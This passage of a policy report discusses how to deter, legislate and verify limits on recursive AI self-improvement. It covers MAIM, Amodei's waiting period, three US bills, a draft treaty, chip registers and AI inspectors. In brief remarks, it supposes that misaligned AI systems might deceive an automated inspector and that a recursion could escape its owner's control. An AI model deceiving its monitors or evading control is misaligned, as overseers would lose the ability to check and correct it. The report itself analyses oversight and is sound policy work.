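Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could overturn this picture, because a lead of a few months would matter far more if each month brought years of progress. They add that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could cause an attack. But Mueller also thinks China might not want to stop an American project. It might let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and hope to use them better.

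The two sides give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Under MAIM, heavy protection is a warning sign, because a state whose project was safe from sabotage would be free to start a recursion. Delaney observes that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the state is doing. The same weak security could let criminals or other hostile groups steal the models, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want to prevent.

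Mazarr recommends protection instead, along with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also keep up with the other's progress and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. They don't try to slow AI down. Both plans would make an attack less tempting, and they make sense if AI improves gradually. But well-protected data centres would not help against a recursion that escaped its owner's control, and they would make that recursion harder for anyone else to stop.

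### Recursion on fewer chips

Sabotage is easiest when AI development depends on a few enormous buildings. Wildeford and Delaney warn that companies may learn to spread training across many smaller sites, or to hide it. A recursion could speed this up. If AI researchers made their own software ten times as efficient, the same research workforce would fit on a tenth of the chips. A project that was easy to find at the start might be much harder to find a few generations later.

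One defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states could agree to keep their computing centralised even after they no longer needed to. States that valued the standoff might do this to reassure their rivals, and could disclose how much compute they had and how they were using it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to help with verification when development needs fewer computers. Arnold objects that those tools don't exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the thresholds that matter. The experiments that AI researchers need could keep a recursion tied to large data centres for some time, but that would be a lucky limit of the technology, not a result of MAIM.

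### Whether any government has adopted it

Mowshowitz argues that MAIM can deter only if each side takes superintelligence seriously, knows that the other does too, and expects an attack if it goes ahead. Deterrence failed with North Korea, which built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and an intelligence recursion is much harder to recognise than a nuclear bomb. Wildeford and Delaney add that people currently regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

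Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. States could make such preparations without publicly adopting MAIM, but this would do little to deter rivals that didn't know about them.

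Delaney estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are personal judgements, and they leave out what would be MAIM's greatest successes, the cases in which the United States never starts a recursion because it fears an attack.

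By December 2026, no government appeared to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, has urged policymakers to put the strategy into practice. Mazarr wrote early in 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Anthropic's and Google's statements about self-improvement later that year may have changed some minds, but governments would have good reason not to say so publicly.

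### How the standoff is meant to end

Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff could hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states move to a form of deterrence they can verify. In the conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, countries meanwhile grow richer from AI and relations between them improve. The countries then carry out a recursion after all, but slowly and under the supervision of several states, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

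A slow recursion under shared supervision would fit the warning about speed and remove the fear that one country was about to dominate the others. It would still need much better safeguards than exist now. The participants would also have more chance to cheat than before, because each would learn how to run a recursion and might only need to speed up its own copy in secret. They would have to agree on a safe pace before starting and be able to check that everyone kept to it.

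## Limits by law and treaty, and how they could be checked

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have a binding limit on automated AI research in force, though proposals had become far more specific over the autumn. American proposals name particular limits but would directly bind only companies in the United States. International proposals would apply more widely but mostly don't specify the limits, except for a 2025 draft treaty that gives exact numbers. All of these proposals need someone to check that companies or states are complying, and verification is their least developed part.

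### A wait between models

Dario Amodei's plan is the most detailed to come from the head of an AI company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require this. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

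The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). These early assessments matter for a recursion because a model can help build its successor long before the public sees it. According to Parekh, government agencies or licensed outside testers could block a release or stop training inside a company. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. A company could not proceed with a model that was more capable than its predecessors but not correspondingly safer.

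The newest part of the plan would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days, and the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

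Suppose a company takes three months to build each generation, which makes four a year. If every new model then waits 60 days before work on its successor starts, a full cycle takes about 151 days, and the company gets through about 2.4 generations a year. The effect depends heavily on how fast the loop was running to begin with:

| Time to build one generation | Generations a year with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
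|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Three months | 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 18 days | 20 | 11 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

A wait between generations slows the fastest loops most. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year. It would also rule out a singularity in Ord's model, because generation times could no longer shrink towards zero. But it would not limit how much more capable each generation was than the last.

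The figures in the table assume that all work on the successor stops during the wait, but a company could continue with its staff and older models. If they worked half as fast as the new model would, they would do 30 days' worth of its work during a 60-day wait. A company that took three months per generation would then produce three generations a year instead of 2.4.

Reviewers would also need to finish in time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within 90 days but not 60.

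A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the law counted a 20% gain on some index as significant, three gains of 7% would add up to more than that without triggering a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had waited, provided they trusted the index.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what else they would limit and who would do the testing.

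| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Training, release, and the use of a much stronger model to improve the next | Government or licensed testers, with evaluators inside companies |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without approval | Independent verification organisations |
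| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Release and internal use, the growth of capabilities, and inputs to development | Government evaluators inside companies |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. An earlier version, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte both backed in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version and the other two proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

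Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which according to Hashim and colleagues would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The administration has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But a licence to release a model comes too late to stop a recursion, since a company could run several generations internally and apply to release only the last.

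The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with AI that designs its successors. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require a company to keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grew or on what went into developing them. It could also demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

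Most of the act would take 18 months to come into effect. By then, companies would have built six more generations of AI if each took three months, or about 30 if each took 18 days. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost at once. But unless government evaluators were already in place, the secretary would have to depend on companies, whistleblowers or outside groups to learn of an emergency.

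The draft has one Republican backer, which makes it the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes regulation more likely, but President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### Who would gain from a speed limit

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios. The term describes an industry shaping its regulation to benefit itself, often by keeping out competitors. In September, Sacks had already told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval. He said in an interview that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up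 to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Some people who want much stricter regulation share part of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic, which is currently winning that competition, shouldn't be trusted to set the pace. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Six weeks later, Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block training. Lawmakers have good reason to ask whether Anthropic would lobby for that power or for its draft bill.

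Whether a waiting period would protect the leading company depends on how the law defines a much stronger model. If the law compares a new model with the best in the industry, the wait falls mainly on the leader, and everyone else gets time to catch up. If it compares the model with the same company's previous one, a company in second place would also have to wait after each big improvement, which would help preserve the leader's advantage. Congress could remove much of the objection by choosing the first definition, but it would then have to accept that the companies catching up might be less careful.

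Liability has some advantages over approval, since it needs no new agency to judge each model and companies know their own systems best. The European Union's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026, so there will soon be some experience to learn from. But courts award damages after the harm, and a company that lost control of its AI might be unable to pay for the consequences or reverse them. The SAFE AI Act would use both methods, testing models beforehand and making developers liable for unintended actions that harm others.

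Commercial pressure also weakens voluntary limits. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and OpenAI has been preparing to. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and that AI investment could make up as much as 2.5% of American economic output next year. A slowdown would therefore affect many people besides the companies' shareholders. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and delayed its next model, but one morning's trading is poor evidence that investors would accept a 90-day wait.

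After Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause earlier in 2026, Scientific American reported that some sceptics saw its warnings as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". The warnings may have helped to sell shares, but a company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to support a law that could stop its training runs.

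Unlike promises, a law would let each company slow down without losing ground to domestic competitors, because they would have to slow down too. Companies could still lose ground to competitors abroad.

### What exactly would the law forbid?

Lawmakers who want to limit recursive self-improvement have to define it first. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, calls the growing use of AI in research "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which "no human intervention is needed". Banning all AI R&D automation would outlaw much of what AI companies already do every day, including most of the coding that Claude does for Anthropic, while a ban on full automation alone would apply only at the end of the process.

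The word "needed" matters in the case that Conitzer's working group discussed, in which AI does all the work and people only approve the steps. If legality depended on whether a human took part, a company that worked this way would be complying. If it depended on whether the AI could manage alone, the company might be breaking the law, but regulators would have to test what the AI could do without help, which might set off the process they wanted to prevent.

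Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term refers to. A model that designs a different model is not, strictly speaking, improving itself, and a badly drafted law could turn this distinction into a loophole. One company's model might improve another company's, or several models might each do part of the work. Amodei's plan largely avoids this problem by regulating the use of a model to improve the next, but it would still need a rule for customers. Without one, a company that had released its new model would have to wait before using it for research, while a rival could buy access and start the same day.

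The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project on these questions. Krystal Jackson, who directs its research on AI security, asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which "configurations" need stronger safeguards (Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*). Her second question concerns how a company has set up an AI rather than the AI itself. For example, an agent could be permitted only to fix faults in training code when an engineer asks. With broader permissions, the same agent on the same chips could choose its own experiments, change the training method and start the next large run without asking anyone.

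Regulators could build on the permission records that companies need to keep anyway to run their computers. A law might forbid any AI from starting a training run above a certain size, using more than a set amount of compute without a person's approval, or changing the software that monitors it. An auditor could check all of these rules without deciding whether the whole arrangement counted as self-improvement. A company could still comply by having someone approve every request, so auditors would also need to test whether the approvers ever refused.

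The SAFE AI Act avoids the definition by regulating growth, inputs and oversight separately. Growth is the hardest to measure. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and a company accused of growing too fast would argue for the assumptions that favoured it. What counts as "meaningful" oversight is also disputable when people read about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. Inputs such as compute are much easier to count, but limiting them would also restrict harmless work.

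### Calls without numbers

If American companies slowed down alone, foreign ones might overtake them. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the example of three-month generations, a 60-day wait sets a company back nearly five months of progress a year. A Chinese competitor keeping the old American pace would close a six-month gap in about 15 months and a twelve-month gap in about two and a half years. This calculation leaves out any help Chinese developers might get from American models and any effect of export controls on their chip supply.

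Employees of AI companies had raised this problem in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that neither companies nor countries wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 19 September, 1,386 people had signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

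The signatories asked for the ability to slow down and left open when to use it. This helped people with very different views sign the same letter, but it also meant that the letter committed no company to anything. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added a warning that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

National leaders followed in September. On the 21st, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which made three demands:

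1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

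That day's list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories could set rules for companies that wanted to sell AI in their markets, but they had no direct authority over the places where a recursion would most likely begin.

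The third demand comes closest to what a limit on recursion would require, but the leaders asked only to "explore" such an institution and named no threshold. The first demand has the same gap as the MONITOR Act if deployment means public release, because AI that does research inside a company may never be released.

In a response on 28 September, *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, endorsed a call by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk. Türk wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. Brakel also urged governments to pay for verification technology built into hardware, which might make a deal between the United States and China possible, and warned them not to shield AI companies from liability in return for cooperation.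 The call for an immediate limit sets no threshold for how much automation is too much.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the September call, but he wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that AI able to build itself without human control was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point", and that nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) traces the remarks to research by the AI Security Institute, which had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. This is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at hacking, but only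 indirect evidence about its ability to run a research programme.

### China and the United States

China has endorsed a principle very close to Burnham's. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI to remain under human control and objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' AI development, which is how China sees American limits on chip exports. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. None of this set a limit on automated research, and because China was absent from the September call, it is unclear what limit it would accept.

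The United States and China have made small agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither can inspect the other's command systems to confirm this, but each has its own strong reasons to comply. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move.

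If one country saw something alarming in the other, such as a sudden change in how a large data centre was operating, its officials could use a hotline to ask for an explanation before anyone considered sabotage. They would, however, be relying on the other government to answer truthfully.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. These aims can conflict. A limit on compute requires a list of who has which chips, and a complete Chinese list would include any that had entered the country in breach of American rules. China would have little reason to declare them if it expected the United States to respond with new penalties. The two countries could agree on an amnesty, but this might look in Washington like a reward for smuggling.

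Hendrycks and colleagues' doubts about voluntary restraint apply to any moratorium that depends on states keeping their word. They add that militaries want some of the abilities that would supposedly trigger a halt, such as hacking. These are strong objections to a bare promise but weaker ones to an agreement that states can check and enforce. A draft of such an agreement already exists.

### A treaty with limits, inspections and force

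In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that included David Abecassis published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more capable AI until it could proceed safely, though people could keep using existing systems. This goes much further than Amodei's plan, which only slows development.

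**Compute limits.** The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to declare the run and accept monitoring. Post-training above 10^23 operations would be banned separately, because a company could otherwise use it to turn an old model into a much stronger one. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needed an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so the largest permitted run would be about a twentieth of that size.

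Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to go into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. If each H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, an undeclared cluster of 16 could train a modest model, using 10^22 operations, in 18 days, but would need roughly five years to reach the limit of 10^24.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If training methods became 2.5 times as efficient every year, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve what takes nearly 16 times as much computing today. The draft therefore lets the coalition lower its thresholds and bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. An intelligence recursion would fall under this ban even without a large training run.

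A technical body would track chips from the factory onwards, monitor their use and visit declared sites. If a member had evidence of a hidden site, the body could demand access to that too. Checking the research ban would be more intrusive, because the evidence might be in people's heads or on an ordinary laptop. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and the members' own intelligence agencies.

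**Penalties.** A state that broke the rules would first face measures such as trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or use military force to destroy a facility. They could take these steps even against countries that had never joined. The draft keeps the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction but adds published limits, a way to investigate suspicions and milder penalties to try first. Using force would still risk war, and a treaty's permission would not make it any safer to attack a nuclear power.

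In principle, the draft answers Hendrycks and colleagues because it provides for both verification and force, but it doesn't show that any state would agree to it. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will is missing and that changes in how companies develop AI could make the agreement less effective. Its limits would also be harder to accept now than in 2025, because companies have built their businesses on models that far exceed them.

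Governments could borrow the methods without adopting the halt. A treaty might allow larger runs but require a 60-day wait between generations, and use the same register of chips to enforce the wait. Either a halt or a wait would work only if inspectors could find the chips and tell what the chips were running.

### Finding the chips

Verification begins with hardware because it is the hardest part of AI development to hide. Some methods for checking it are already in use, while others are only ideas.

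| Method | What it could establish | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Yes |
| Chip register | Who has the chips, and where | Only in parts, such as sales records and export licences |
| Evaluators inside a company | What its AI systems do and who directs them | Yes, at some American companies and with their consent |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run was what its owner claimed | In research, but not under any treaty |
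| AI inspector that gives only a verdict | Whether a site keeps the rules, without revealing its secrets | No |
| Joint off-switch | Nothing by itself, but it could stop a violation | No |

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a register could start at the factory. Each chip would get an identity that was hard to forge, and its owner would report every sale, move and breakdown. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips they found with the list. They could check a random sample rather than every chip. If 5% of the chips on the list were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time.

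Random checks would reveal that chips had left a declared site, but not where they had gone. Under current export controls, sellers can easily lose track of their chips. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of this. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren also challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. A treaty register would need better records, and it would have to cover millions of chips that companies had already sold.

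Inspectors could also look for secret data centres by their power use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, as much as a large town. It requires heavy power lines or its own generators, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, little more than two or three home chargers for electric cars. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of finding a huge secret project, but would have little chance of finding every small cluster.

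Requiring owners to declare large clusters may be enough while a recursion needs enormous amounts of compute. If better software reduced that need, treaty members would have to lower the size above which a cluster must be declared.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

An inspector who knows that a building contains 100,000 chips still knows very little about whether they are running a recursion. A large training run is the easiest activity to recognise, because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly for weeks, whereas chips used to answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups of chips, or limit the connections between them to make a large run impractical.

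Automated research would be much harder to spot, because ten thousand copies of a model designing its successor could look very much like ten thousand copies fixing bank software. The successor would eventually need a training run, which inspectors might notice, but most of the research would be over by then.

A developer could make a declared run easier to check by saving the model's state at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the training in each, and see whether they got the same result. If they did, the developer probably described the run honestly. They would not learn where the ideas for the run came from, or anything about chips the developer hadn't declared.

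To find out whether people were still directing the research, inspectors would have to see what instructions agents received, who approved which experiments, and what happened when someone said no. METR's staff have come close to this at Anthropic, but only with the company's permission. An American company would be far less willing to let in Chinese inspectors, who might learn how to build its next model, and a Chinese company would have the same worry about Americans.

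States therefore face a trade-off between checking thoroughly and keeping secrets. Rivals in a Stag Hunt need only assurance that the other side will comply, so they could accept less thorough checks than rivals in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where inspectors must catch violations often enough for penalties to deter them.

### Verdicts and off-switches

An AI inspector of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for might ease the trade-off, because it could read everything and report almost nothing. The process might go like this:

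1. The two countries agree on the rules, on the AI that will check them and on the few answers it may give, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".
2. Experts from both sides examine the AI for hidden instructions and install it on a sealed computer at the site.
3. The AI reads the site's code, logs and approval records, and compares them with readings from sensors on the chips and cables.
4. It gives its verdict, and both sides watch as technicians erase everything else.

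A weekly yes-or-no verdict would reveal at most 52 bits a year, far too little to pass on a model's design. Each country would still have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector or fed it false records. The inspector might also be less capable than the AI systems it examined, which might try to deceive it if they were misaligned.

An automated inspector would make mistakes often enough to matter. If it checked 100 sites a week and wrongly reported a violation in 1% of cases, it would raise about one false alarm a week. Because it would reveal only its verdict, the accused country would struggle to show what had gone wrong. The two sides would need a second stage in which a few human inspectors could see the evidence for a disputed verdict. This would sacrifice some secrecy, but only in those cases.

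A joint off-switch would give both countries a way to respond to a violation. Chips could be designed to run only with a licence that expired every few weeks, and to accept a new one only if both countries had signed it. If either refused, the chips would stop when the licence expired. Each country could therefore shut down the other's chips without a cyberattack or a missile, using a method the other had agreed to in advance.

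If such a switch covered every advanced chip, either country could shut down the other's hospitals, banks and defence systems during an unrelated dispute. Limiting the switch to a jointly supervised project, or to the largest research clusters, would reduce that danger. The two countries could also agree that a refusal must name a suspected violation, or that the chips would slow down before they stopped.

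If the switch were added to existing chips, a determined owner could almost always remove it. It would have to be built into new chips, and until those replaced the old ones, one country could keep a recursion running on hardware that the other couldn't turn off.
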